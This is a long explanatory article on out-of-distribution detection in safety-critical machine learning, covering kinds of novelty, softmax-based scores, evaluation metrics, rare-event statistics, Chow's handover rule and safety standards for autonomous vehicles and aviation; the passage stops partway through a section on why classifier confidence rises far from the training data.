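# Why Detecting Novel Inputs Matters for Safety-Critical Machine Learning

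## What counts as a novel input and what a detector does

A classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories. Its developers train it on examples such as street photographs with every object labelled. It then gives each new input a label from the list, even if none is correct. Thomas Dietterich's *Anomaly Detection in Machine Learning and Computer Vision* gives the example of a self-driving car trained in Europe that encounters a kangaroo in Australia. If the list contains only pedestrians, cyclists and deer, the classifier will label the kangaroo as one of those, possibly with high confidence, and the software that steers and brakes will act on that label.

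Out-of-distribution detection is the attempt to identify novel inputs while a system is running. Interest in it is greatest where a wrong answer can injure someone, as in cars, aircraft and hospitals. An input is novel only in comparison with something else, and researchers have chosen different points of comparison.

An input usually counts as novel, or out-of-distribution (OOD), if it comes from outside the training distribution, the population of inputs from which the training examples came. Inputs from that population are in-distribution. Developers have only a finite sample of the population and must infer the rest, so its boundary is uncertain. Most models also rely on what *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-world assumption, that inputs met in use come from the same distribution as the training data. A model's accuracy on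 test images from the same source is a good guide to its accuracy in use only as far as that assumption holds.

"Anomaly" is a looser term for an input that differs markedly from most others. A deer lit by headlights in a snowstorm may be an anomaly and still be a rare member of the training distribution. Usage varies, however, and Dietterich defines an anomaly as a data point that comes from a different process than the ordinary ones, which is close to what others mean by "out-of-distribution."

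### Kinds of novelty

Semantic shift is novelty in what the input is. The kangaroo is an example, because no label on the list is correct. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) describes the same problem in a classifier for freshwater insects that Dietterich helped build around 2010. Biologists use the mix of species in a stream to work out what pollutants have been in the water. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 groups, and the classifier identified about 90% of specimens correctly. But the world has roughly 76,000 species of freshwater insect, about 1,200 of them in the United States, and a net also brings up leaves and rubbish. A simple method for separating unlisted species from the 54 listed groups had an equal error rate of 20%, meaning that at one setting it accepted 20% of novel specimens and rejected 20% of familiar ones. Dietterich concluded that the classifier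 was unusable without a way to handle novel species.

Covariate shift is novelty in how a known thing appears. The distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, while the relation between input and correct label, p(y|x), stays the same. A standard example from driving is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. In a medical example, *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to distinguish brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of cognitively normal people, and held back every scan from one type of scanner. The held-back scans show the same two groups, so the right label is still available, but the images look slightly different.

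The kind of shift depends on both the input and the list of labels. Dietterich's slides include the example of a chihuahua shown to a classifier whose only dogs in training were beagles and golden retrievers. If the label is "dog", the classifier can still be right because only the dog's appearance is new, but if the labels are breeds, none of them is correct. The same distinction applies in a clinic when a patient has a new subtype of a known disease.

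Novel inputs also differ in how far they are from the training data. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines near novelty as inputs close to the training set, which a detector easily confuses with familiar ones, and far novelty as inputs so different that they are very easy to detect. A person riding a Onewheel (an electric board with a single wheel in the middle) on the road is near novelty because most of the picture is an upright person, while a light aircraft on the road is far novelty. For the brain-scan model, Gutbrod and colleagues used scans with stroke lesions as near novelty and scans of hearts and abdomens as far novelty. The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) instead defines near inputs as those that belong to new classes but share the style of the training images, and far inputs as those that also have an obviously different style. The two definitions mostly agree,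 but neither gives a measurable cut-off.

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining several detectors, argues that the classifier ought to handle a known class in an unusual style, so such inputs count as familiar and only new classes should raise an alarm. Gutbrod and colleagues disagree in the case of medicine, where training data are often too scarce for a model to cope with every scanner. Some of the people in their brain-scan collection also have CT scans, with the same diagnoses, so these scans are strictly a covariate shift. But the shrinkage of brain tissue that helps to reveal Alzheimer's disease is less visible on CT, and the team classed the scans as near novelty because they expected the classifier to be unreliable on them. Their position is better for safety, because a model can still misclassify an input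 that has a correct label.

### Training data, intended conditions and competence

The argument over covariate shift is partly about which of three boundaries matters, and people tend to confuse them. The first is the edge of the training distribution. The second is the edge of the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions, such as weather, geography and time of day, in which a system is specified to operate and its makers claim it is safe. The third is the edge of the model's competence, the set of inputs it handles correctly.

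Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish three cases using the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese traffic sign lies outside the operational design domain (ODD), so the makers never claimed the detector would handle it. A rare European sign lies inside the ODD, but only a few training images contain it, so the model may not have learned it. A third sign is in the training data, but the developers tuned training for the best overall score, and the resulting model happens not to recognise it.

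The three signs call for different remedies. A satellite-positioning check could detect that the car has left Europe without looking at any sign. More photographs would help with the rare sign, and a novelty detector might catch it in the meantime. Strictly, the rare sign is an anomaly, a rare member of the training distribution, but Hodge and colleagues count it as out-of-distribution for the model, and in practice a handful of examples may be little better than none. The unlearned sign is the hardest to catch because it resembles the training data, so a novelty detector has no basis for flagging it. Catching it requires failure detection, which predicts whether the model's answer is wrong, regardless of whether the input is novel.

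Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a safety monitor should aim to detect the model's failures, since models get some novel inputs right and some familiar ones wrong. In their experiments, the monitor that was best at spotting novelty was not the best at catching errors.

An aircraft landing system shows how much these boundaries can differ. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) studied a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image during approach. They defined an ODD, chiefly a cone of permitted positions and angles for the aircraft, and checked a public set of 12,212 synthetic training images against it. Only 64% of the images fell inside the ODD. The team discarded the other 36% before training because they showed conditions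 in which the system was never meant to work.

They then built a monitor for each boundary. The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the cone. The novelty monitor measured four properties of the image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejected images with extreme values. The failure monitor compared the network's internal activity with the activity typical of its correct detections. On 2,212 fresh images, the network erred on 20.2%. Alone, the monitors caught errors on 4.6%, 4.1% and 4.0% of the images. Together they caught errors on 9.7%, a little under half of all the errors, so they caught largely different errors. This fits the idea that the boundaries differ, though some of the gain may only mean that three crude monitors miss different things. The combination also rejected images that the network had handled correctly, and these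 made up 31.1% of the whole set.

A second test shows that a network can still be correct on novel inputs. The team added mild random noise to the images, and the network's error rate rose to 31.9%. The novelty monitor rejected almost every image. The images were unlike the training data, and the monitor caught every error, but the network had found the runway correctly in about two thirds of the rejected images. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable when such images are rare. For an aircraft on final approach, whether it is acceptable also depends on what happens after an image is rejected.

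### From score to fallback

A detector works in steps, and the first is to give each input a novelty score. The best-known score uses the classifier's own output. Before it settles on a label, a neural network computes a number called a logit for each label on its list, higher for labels that fit better. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities:

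pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The maximum softmax probability is the largest probability a classifier assigns to any class. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed using it as a detector because it tends to be lower for novel inputs and misclassified ones than for correctly classified ones.

Suppose the labels are pedestrian, cyclist and deer, and an ordinary photograph of a pedestrian produces logits of 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, which sum to 58.3, so the maximum probability is 54.6/58.3, or 0.94. The kangaroo produces logits of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5. The exponentials are 7.4, 4.5 and 1.6, which sum to 13.5, so the maximum probability is 0.55. The classifier labels both inputs "pedestrian". Subtracting the maximum probability from 1 gives a score that rises with novelty, which is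 0.06 for the pedestrian and 0.45 for the kangaroo.

The detector then compares each score with a threshold. At a threshold of 0.30, it flags the kangaroo but not the pedestrian. *Igeood* (2022) states an equivalent rule in terms of maximum probability, flagging an input when that probability is at or below a chosen value. Developers often set the threshold using only familiar data, for instance so that 99% of validation images score below it, because they have no representative sample of future novel inputs. A lower threshold catches more novel inputs but produces more false alarms. No reasonable threshold would catch the kangaroo if its logits were 6, 1 and 0, which give a maximum probability of 0.99. This can happen because confidence does not reliably fall as inputs move away from the training data.

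An alarm improves safety only through the fallback it triggers, such as slowing down, stopping, declining to answer, or passing the case to a person. The best fallback depends on the kind of novelty. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (2020) sorts unsuitable inputs to a chest X-ray model into three groups: unrelated images, wrongly prepared images such as a side view where the model expects a frontal one, and images of diseases absent from the training data. A technician can replace a side view with a frontal one in minutes, but a patient with one of those diseases needs a radiologist, and a single novelty score does not distinguish these two cases.

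### Measuring a detector

Hodge and colleagues advise engineers to set numerical targets for a detector, such as a false-positive rate at a stated true-positive rate, instead of asking for a "robust" one. Two figures dominate the research literature, and ten invented scores are enough to compute both:

| Inputs | Novelty scores |
|---|---|
| Five familiar | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.55 |
| Five novel | 0.30, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 |

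AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of novel inputs caught against the share of familiar inputs flagged as the threshold moves. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that this area can be read more simply as the probability that a random novel input gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The five novel and five familiar inputs here form 25 pairs. The novel input at 0.30 scores higher than three of the familiar inputs, and each of the other four novel inputs scores higher than all five. The novel input therefore scores higher in 23 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.92.

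FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the novel ones. With only five novel inputs, catching at least 95% means catching them all, so the detector must flag everything that scores 0.30 or higher. That includes the familiar inputs at 0.40 and 0.55, two of the five, so the FPR95 is 40%. The same detector has an AUROC of 0.92, which sounds excellent. Its FPR95 sounds much worse because the threshold has to drop to 0.30 to catch a single low-scoring novel input.

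Published FPR95 figures may not be comparable, because papers compute them in two ways. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) computes FPR95 as above, but *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) sets the threshold so that 95% of *familiar* inputs pass, then reports the share of novel inputs that also pass. On the ten scores, this second method passes everything up to 0.55, including one novel input in five, so the figure is 20% instead of 40%. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found papers that cite one another but switch between the two conventions without explanation.

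Neither AUROC nor FPR95 reflects how rare novel inputs are in deployment. If one image in 10,000 is novel, a detector that flags 40% of familiar images raises roughly 4,000 false alarms for each correct one.

### Early work

Detectors of this kind predate the name. In the early 1990s, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University was working on the Navlab, a self-driving van. His paper *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* describes the small neural network that steered it from a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels. He also trained the network to reproduce the image from its own compressed internal representation. Because it had few internal units, the network learned to encode little beyond the road edges and lane markings common in its training images, so its reconstructions of unfamiliar scenes were distorted. On a quarter-mile stretch where a single-lane path became a two-lane street,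 the reconstruction error had a correlation of 0.92 with the steering error.

That evidence comes from one stretch of road, but Pomerleau also used the signal to control the van. The van drove faster when the reconstruction was good, and when several networks trained on different roads ran side by side, the system followed the one that reconstructed the scene best. This let the van drive on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour. Pomerleau credited the method's success to the small network and its narrow training. Dietterich's later experience supports this explanation. Large modern networks tend to learn to compress images in general, including novel ones, and very few people have got the method to work with them.

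*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, made the problem part of the AI safety research agenda. They wanted a model that often performs well on a changed distribution and signals when it is performing badly. One of their examples is an office-cleaning robot that tries to wash a pet with soap because it encountered no pets in training. They noted that many available statistical methods assume pure covariate shift, which nobody can verify without labels from the new distribution. They also noted that there may not be time to ask a person for help.

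A few months later Hendrycks and Gimpel gave the field a common test. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), their paper coined the term "out-of-distribution detection" and showed researchers how to evaluate detectors with existing datasets, by training on one and then mixing in images from another. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, yet the score still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits usually got even higher confidence. Detection was much harder when the novel inputs were more like the familiar ones. With a classifier for the 100 categories of everyday images in CIFAR-100, maximum softmax probability separated familiar images from photographs of unrelated scenes with an AUROC of 0.91. In a later experiment that Dietterich reports, the network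 was trained on 80 of those categories and the other 20 served as the novel inputs, and the same score reached an AUROC of only 0.67.

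## The argument from rare events and costly errors

The usual case for novelty detection is about risk and requires no theory of how neural networks work. Dietterich summarized it in *Making AI Safe in an Unpredictable World*, an interview published by Creighton (2018). A car's classifier will mistake unfamiliar objects for familiar ones, so the car needs an anomaly detector. If the detector raises an alarm, the car should take a safety action its designers chose beforehand, such as slowing down and pulling over.

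Written out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Systems in open environments meet inputs that their training did not cover.
2. Models err more often on those inputs than on familiar ones.
3. The errors are silent, because the model's output looks much as it does when the model is right.
4. Some of the errors cost lives.
5. A safe response exists that costs much less than an error.
6. So the system needs a way to notice such inputs in time to respond.

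None of the five premises holds for every system. A robot in a fenced factory cell may run for years without receiving a novel input, and a film recommender can often be wrong without hurting anyone. Each premise also needs its own kind of evidence.

### Why testing cannot exhaust the tail

Supporting the premise about uncovered inputs requires counting how often a system in use meets inputs unlike any its developers collected. An obvious response is to keep testing until this almost never happens, and the time required can be calculated with simple statistics.

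Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that a clean record leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. A thousand trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000.

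In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to cars. The fatality rate on American roads in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a fatality rate of that size to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, for which the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles over about 400 years.

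The robotaxi operator Waymo has now driven almost as far as the smaller figure, with 271.3 million miles logged without a human driver through June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. This is strong evidence that the cars are safer overall than human drivers where they operate. Waymo's headline figures combine deaths and serious injuries, so they do not include a separate fatality rate.

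The record is weaker evidence about conditions the fleet has yet to meet. In a mailing-list message quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini pointed out that the RAND inference assumes the system and its pattern of use don't change. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) raises the same problem about such statistical models in general. They often assume a constant failure rate and independent miles, but these assumptions may fail once a company updates the software or the environment changes, as it does in a fleet's first winter in a snowy city.

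Mileage data can put an upper limit on the failure rate, but it doesn't measure how many kinds of event are still missing from the record. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the probability that the next observation belongs to an unseen type. This is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If a fleet has recorded a million scenes and 400 types of scene appear only once, the probability that the next scene is of a new type is about 400/1,000,000, or one in 2,500.

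If we pick one of the million scenes at random and treat it as the last to arrive, its type is new only if it is one of the 400 scenes whose type appears only once. The chance of that is 400 in a million, and the next real scene has nearly the same chance of being a new type. If each car met one scene a minute, a single car would meet an unseen type about every 42 hours, and a fleet of 1,000 cars would meet 24 an hour.

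The result depends on how finely the fleet's analysts define a type. "Pedestrian" will have thousands of sightings, while "pedestrian carrying a ladder in fog" may have one. Ohannessian and Mossel also proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that nobody can learn the probability of unseen types to a given relative accuracy without some assumption about how the types are distributed. The estimate is therefore least dependable when the remaining probability is very small, which is when a safety engineer most needs it. If no type appeared exactly once in a million scenes, the estimate would be zero, and it would be reckless to certify a car on that basis.

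*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) brings this kind of estimate to machine learning and applies it to small sensing devices. It extends the idea from situations that never appear in the data to those that appear too rarely for a model to handle reliably, and it notes that researchers have rarely connected such estimates with the risks of deployment. Road-safety researchers have mostly estimated the frequency of scenarios they already know. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) tags recorded driving with labels such as "lane changing" and "braking", searches for combinations of tags, and counts how often each combination occurs per hour. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) estimates the probability of a dangerous outcome by running simulated traffic drawn from an assumed distribution. Both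 methods help with known risks, but the first cannot count a scenario that nobody has tagged, and the second cannot simulate an event missing from the assumed distribution.

### The shape of the tail

Philip Koopman, who works on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that the number of different surprises matters as much as their total frequency. His *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) compares two hypothetical worlds in which a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. In each, the developers drive a billion test miles and fix everything they find.

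| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between sightings of any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Result of a billion test miles | Each kind seen about 10 times | About 1% of kinds seen |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | With luck, no surprises remain | 1.01 million |

If there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, a billion miles of testing and about a thousand repairs leave the car almost as dangerous as before. Developers could use the Good-Turing estimate to distinguish this case from the one with 100 kinds. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the thousand surprises would be of a kind seen only once, so the chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is about 99%. With 100 kinds, almost none of the surprises would be of a kind seen only once.

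A distribution is heavy-tailed when rare events are so numerous that together they account for much of the probability. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concluded that such a distribution could make any process of driving, failing and fixing ineffective, and that vehicles will need "a way to detect that they are encountering a surprise". Koopman's figures are illustrations, however, and a question mark follows "Heavy Tail Distribution" on the slide. Only logs from large fleets, with a count of each kind of surprise, could show how heavy the tail is.

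Some rare events come from within the training distribution. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares driving data with Powerball lottery tickets. The odds of winning the grand prize are 1 in 292 million, so a sample of a million tickets will almost certainly contain no grand prize, even though the prize is part of the distribution. Severe crashes are likewise rare but part of the distribution of driving data.

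Many surprises are also familiar things in unusual arrangements. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) mention stop signs printed on shirts, mounted on the sides of buses, or held upside down by a traffic officer. Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on a stop sign's pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross, and go. If the person is a construction worker holding up the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign around. Any decent training set includes people, poles and stop signs, so a detector that scores objects one at a time would have no basis for raising an alarm.

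### From novel input to injury

A model will always misidentify an object from a class it has never learned, as with the kangaroo. When familiar things appear in unfamiliar conditions, the error rate varies widely and has to be measured. The network that Dario and colleagues tested, for instance, still found the runway in most of the noisy images. The relevant evidence compares one model's error rate on familiar inputs with its error rate on each kind of unfamiliar input, because a result for noise does not carry over to snow.

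Low confidence gives warning of some errors but not others. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) lists overconfidence among the reasons that ordinary safety methods are insufficient for neural networks, because a network can deliver a wrong output with high confidence. Confidence does drop on average for novel inputs, as Hendrycks and Gimpel found, but there are too many exceptions for a model's own output to be a sufficient warning. The important figure is therefore the share of errors that a model makes with high confidence, which an average over all its errors can hide.

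An error also has to affect braking or steering before it can hurt anyone. A car that mistakes a kangaroo for a deer will probably still slow down. Some safety checks don't use the classifier at all. Ferreira and colleagues describe a mobile factory robot that compares its braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser senses, regardless of what the obstacle is.

Koopman's 2018 slides generalise this design into a "doer" and a "checker". A complex component that nobody fully trusts does the driving, while a simple component, built to a higher standard, enforces safe limits. The arrangement suits motion control. Koopman's chart of how to validate each part of a self-driving car lists an established method for the control software but only question marks for machine-learned perception. A simple checker can enforce a speed limit but cannot detect that the camera has missed a cyclist.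 To show that such misses cause deaths, investigators have to trace particular injuries to particular inputs, as they do after crashes and medical incidents.

### Whether a cheaper response exists

Dietterich's general advice in the interview was that "removing energy from the system is a good idea", which for a car usually means slowing down. Dietterich also described cases where braking is dangerous. If the unidentified object is a blanket of snow on an icy day, hard braking may cause a skid or a collision from behind. A car also creates a danger if it brakes abruptly for a newspaper blowing across the road, which a human driver would ignore.

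The harm from stopping also depends on how many vehicles stop at once. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Yoshida describes a December power outage in San Francisco during which hundreds of Waymo cars stalled and snarled traffic across the city. Stalled cars in those numbers can block an ambulance, while a single one is a nuisance. Because one unusual event can set off alarms across a whole fleet, an estimate that treats each alarm separately will understate the harm a fallback can do.

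Robotaxi companies also use remote assistants, who help when a car's software is uncertain. Koopman considers them indispensable outside tightly limited conditions and lists what their help depends on. The car has to detect when it needs help. The assistant has to understand the scene, which may take tens of seconds and may depend on something the car passed a quarter of a mile back. The assistant then needs enough time and enough control over the car to resolve the problem, and has to make the right decision, because a car that could not read a traffic light cannot correct an assistant who misreads it.

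A system can also do without novelty detection if it is always cautious. A shuttle that never exceeds walking pace on a private campus already drives as cautiously as a novelty alarm would make it drive. The argument for detection applies to systems that would lose too much of their usefulness if they were always kept slow or confined to closed surroundings.

### When to hand over

Weighing a costly error against a cheap handover has an exact form known as Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who derived it for machines that read printed characters. Let e be the probability that the model's answer to a given input is wrong, L the cost of acting on a wrong answer, and H the cost of handing the input over to a person or another fallback. Acting on a right answer costs nothing, so acting costs eL on average. Handing over costs H whatever the model would have answered. Handing over is therefore cheaper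 when

eL > H, which is the same as e > H/L

If an error is 1,000 times as bad as a handover, the threshold is an error probability of 0.001, so the system should act only on answers that are at least 99.9% likely to be right. At an error probability of 0.0005, acting is on average half as bad as a handover, so the system should act. At 0.002, acting is twice as bad, so the system should hand over.

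The person who takes over can also be wrong. If that happens with probability h, the expected loss from a handover is H + hL, and the threshold rises to H/L + h. With an assistant who misjudges one case in 200, the threshold would rise from 0.001 to 0.006.

The rule depends on an accurate value of e, and a model's confidence is a poor substitute for it on novel inputs. Ideally, that confidence would be calibrated. In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, when a calibrated model predicts a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. Developers can check calibration on test data that resemble the training data, but Hendrycks and colleagues call calibration on data unlike the training data the greater challenge.

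Suppose the earlier classifier, whose only labels are pedestrian, cyclist and deer, outputs logits of 9, 1 and 0 for a kangaroo. The maximum softmax probability is 0.9995, which implies an error probability of about 0.0005. That is half the threshold, so the car acts. The true error probability is 1 because none of the labels is correct, so the expected loss from acting equals that of 1,000 handovers instead of half of one.

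Splitting e into two parts shows what a novelty detector would have to supply:

e = P(novel) × P(wrong | novel) + P(familiar) × P(wrong | familiar)

All four probabilities refer to the current input. Calibration on ordinary test data helps only with the last one. For an object of a new class, P(wrong | novel) is 1, so if an error is 1,000 times as bad as a handover, a probability of novelty above 1 in 1,000 justifies a handover. A detector that only ranks inputs by how unusual they are does not provide this probability. Developers have to convert its scores into probabilities without a representative sample of future novel inputs.

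The threshold is also very low. Suppose one scene in 2,500 is of an unseen type, as in the Good-Turing example, and the model gets every such scene wrong. The car should then hand over control when a scene's score is at least 2.5 times as common among unseen types as among familiar ones. For inputs right at the threshold, a developer who followed this rule exactly would accept 999 false alarms for each real one.

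### Warnings for operators

A person who has to answer those alarms will not consider each one afresh. Hendrycks and colleagues look at detection from the operator's point of view, comparing future machine-learning systems with nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are hazardous but have had relatively few catastrophes. The bodies that run them, which researchers call high-reliability organisations, depend on early warnings. Hendrycks and colleagues regard anomaly detectors as a crucial tool because the detectors can alert operators to a potential hazard before it does damage.

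A detector has to catch most hazards with few false alarms, because operators who receive too many stop responding, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Chow's rule covers single decisions and leaves this effect out, but in its terms, false alarms increase h, the chance that the person who takes over gets it wrong. A threshold that is right for one input can therefore be wrong for a control room, especially since novel inputs are rare and most alarms will be false. Operators also need to know how an anomaly arose and whether it is a nuisance or a danger, which they can't learn from a score alone.

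Warnings must also arrive early. In the 2010 Flash Crash, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite, automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market conditions, amplified one another's reactions, and erased a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. Alerting a person halfway through would have been of little use.

The evidence for this argument is an analogy with nuclear plants, where engineers know from physics what range of temperatures is normal. Nobody has an equivalent range for photographs of streets. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that detectors for large-scale images could not even flag random noise reliably. The analogy shows what operators would need from a detector. Testing whether operators benefit from existing detectors would require comparing similar sites with and without alarms, and counting both the incidents that staff prevented and the alarms they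 ignored.

### Safety cases and standards

In an ordinary car, the driver notices when something unexpected happens. Koopman (2024) lists jobs that nobody does once the driver is gone, starting with handling surprises in the environment and enforcing the vehicle's operational limits. Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that industry safety standards have not adapted to the driver's absence, because their terminology emphasises specific hazards that engineers have already identified and keeps assumptions from vehicles under human supervision.

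The loss of the driver affects how engineers justify a system's safety. They usually do so with a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For an autonomous vehicle that environment is the ODD, so the claim is that the vehicle is acceptably safe while inside its ODD, and it gives no assurance outside it. Hodge and colleagues conclude that the system must recognise when it leaves the ODD, and that in complex environments this requires monitoring with techniques such as out-of-distribution detection. They also want the system to log any breach of its safety requirements while in use, because a breach can invalidate the safety case.

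The logic is sound, but it supports a monitor for the ODD more directly than a novelty detector. A map, a clock and a rain sensor can check many of the stated limits without any machine learning. A novelty detector is useful for breaches that no one thought to write down. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a sensor mounting that degrades and starts to vibrate, which changes the images while the weather, place and time of day all remain within limits. A car that can drive anywhere can never leave its ODD, because its ODD is the whole world. It can still meet conditions that its model has not learned, and only some form of novelty or failure detection addresses that problem.

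The main standards all deal with unknown conditions, and they leave the choice of method largely to developers:

- ISO 21448 covers harm from a vehicle that works as designed when the design itself is inadequate, for instance a camera that cannot cope with low sun. The 2022 edition sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and asks developers to reduce both the known and the unknown hazardous ones. The preliminary edition of 2019 already included field monitoring, as *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) notes.
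- ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, applies to AI components in road vehicles. It asks for a safety argument about the component and for measures to keep it safe in operation, including monitoring.
- UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products. It requires a safety case, which developers have to keep up to date with data from the field. The abstract of Koopman's *ICSE keynote* (2022) traces the standard to decades of robotics work at Carnegie Mellon.
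- The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its machine-learning guidance in 2024. It asks applicants to define an ODD for the machine-learning component and to monitor whether inputs stay inside it.

These documents show that safety engineers take unknown conditions seriously, but not that the monitoring works. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) reports that existing research on the problem ISO 21448 addresses had done little to help engineers identify and measure new hazardous factors. *Positive Trust Balance* adds that if the tail is heavy, finding enough of the unknown hazards may be unaffordable, even when all the evidence about known hazards suggests that the vehicle is safe enough to deploy.

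Monitoring after deployment can partly address this problem. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, suggest that a company could search aggressively for unusual scenarios in operation and respond to each near miss before a similar event causes a loss. The safety case would then depend partly on how quickly the company responds. They add that this argument must account for edge cases that affect many vehicles at once, which would leave the company no time to learn from the first near miss.

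### Making models robust instead

If models gave correct answers on novel inputs, nobody would need to detect those inputs, so the effort might be better spent on improving the models. Hendrycks and colleagues treat robustness (withstanding hazards) and monitoring (identifying them) as separate problems and want work on both. Whether one can replace the other depends on what each requires.

Robustness helps only when one of the model's labels is correct for the input. A known object in fog, such as a cyclist, still has a correct label. Robustness is the better remedy in that case, because a car that recognises the cyclist can carry on driving, while a car that raises an alarm has to slow down or stop. If the object belongs to a new class, none of the existing labels is correct, and no amount of training on them will change that. Developers can add a catch-all label such as "unknown object",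 but a model that uses that label correctly is performing novelty detection.

Robustness also requires a model to generalize from the events in its training data to events nobody imagined. If each kind of surprise needs its own fix, then in Koopman's example with 100,000 kinds, fixing the surprises found over a billion miles yields about a 1% improvement. If learning from one surprise resolves thousands of kinds at once, the heavy tail is much less of an obstacle, and this is the main hope behind training models on very broad data. Waymo's record offers some support, since its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than the human benchmark, which would be hard to explain if the cars failed in every unfamiliar scene. But that record covers the whole service, and Koopman describes current robotaxis as hybrids of computer and human driver, so the crash figures don't separate what the model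 handled from what it passed to a person.

Attempts to fix an error can also fail. Koopman cites a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. Koopman suspects that systems trained end to end, from sensor data to driving commands, are hard to correct once they have learned the wrong behavior.

For detection to help, novel inputs must differ from familiar ones in something the detector measures, developers must set a threshold without examples of future surprises, and the fallback must work in the time available. Koopman, who thinks robotaxis need this kind of detection, says that getting a car to detect when it needs help is "far from a solved problem".

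Chow's rule shows roughly how accurate a model would have to be to make detection unnecessary. A model that was right on 99% of novel inputs would be a great achievement, but its average error probability on them would still be 0.01. If an error is 1,000 times as bad as a handover, that is ten times the threshold of 0.001 above which handing over is the better choice. Unless the model could identify which novel inputs it was likely to get wrong, the system would still have to separate novel inputs from familiar ones.

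## Mathematical results on whether a model can recognise what it has not seen

The simplest way to detect novel inputs would be to use the confidence that a classifier already produces. This works only if confidence falls as inputs move away from the training data, but in a very common type of neural network it eventually rises.

A model with two classes and a single input number, a, shows why. Its logits are a for the first class and −a for the second, so the gap between them is 2a, and softmax gives the first class a probability of

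1 / (1 + e^(−2a))

The model's confidence is 0.88 at a = 1 and 0.99995 at a = 5. If every training example lay between −1 and 1, an input of 5 would be unlike all of them, yet the model would assign it higher confidence than it assigns to any training example. Confidence increases with distance from the boundary between the classes at a = 0, so it keeps rising as inputs move away from the data in either direction.

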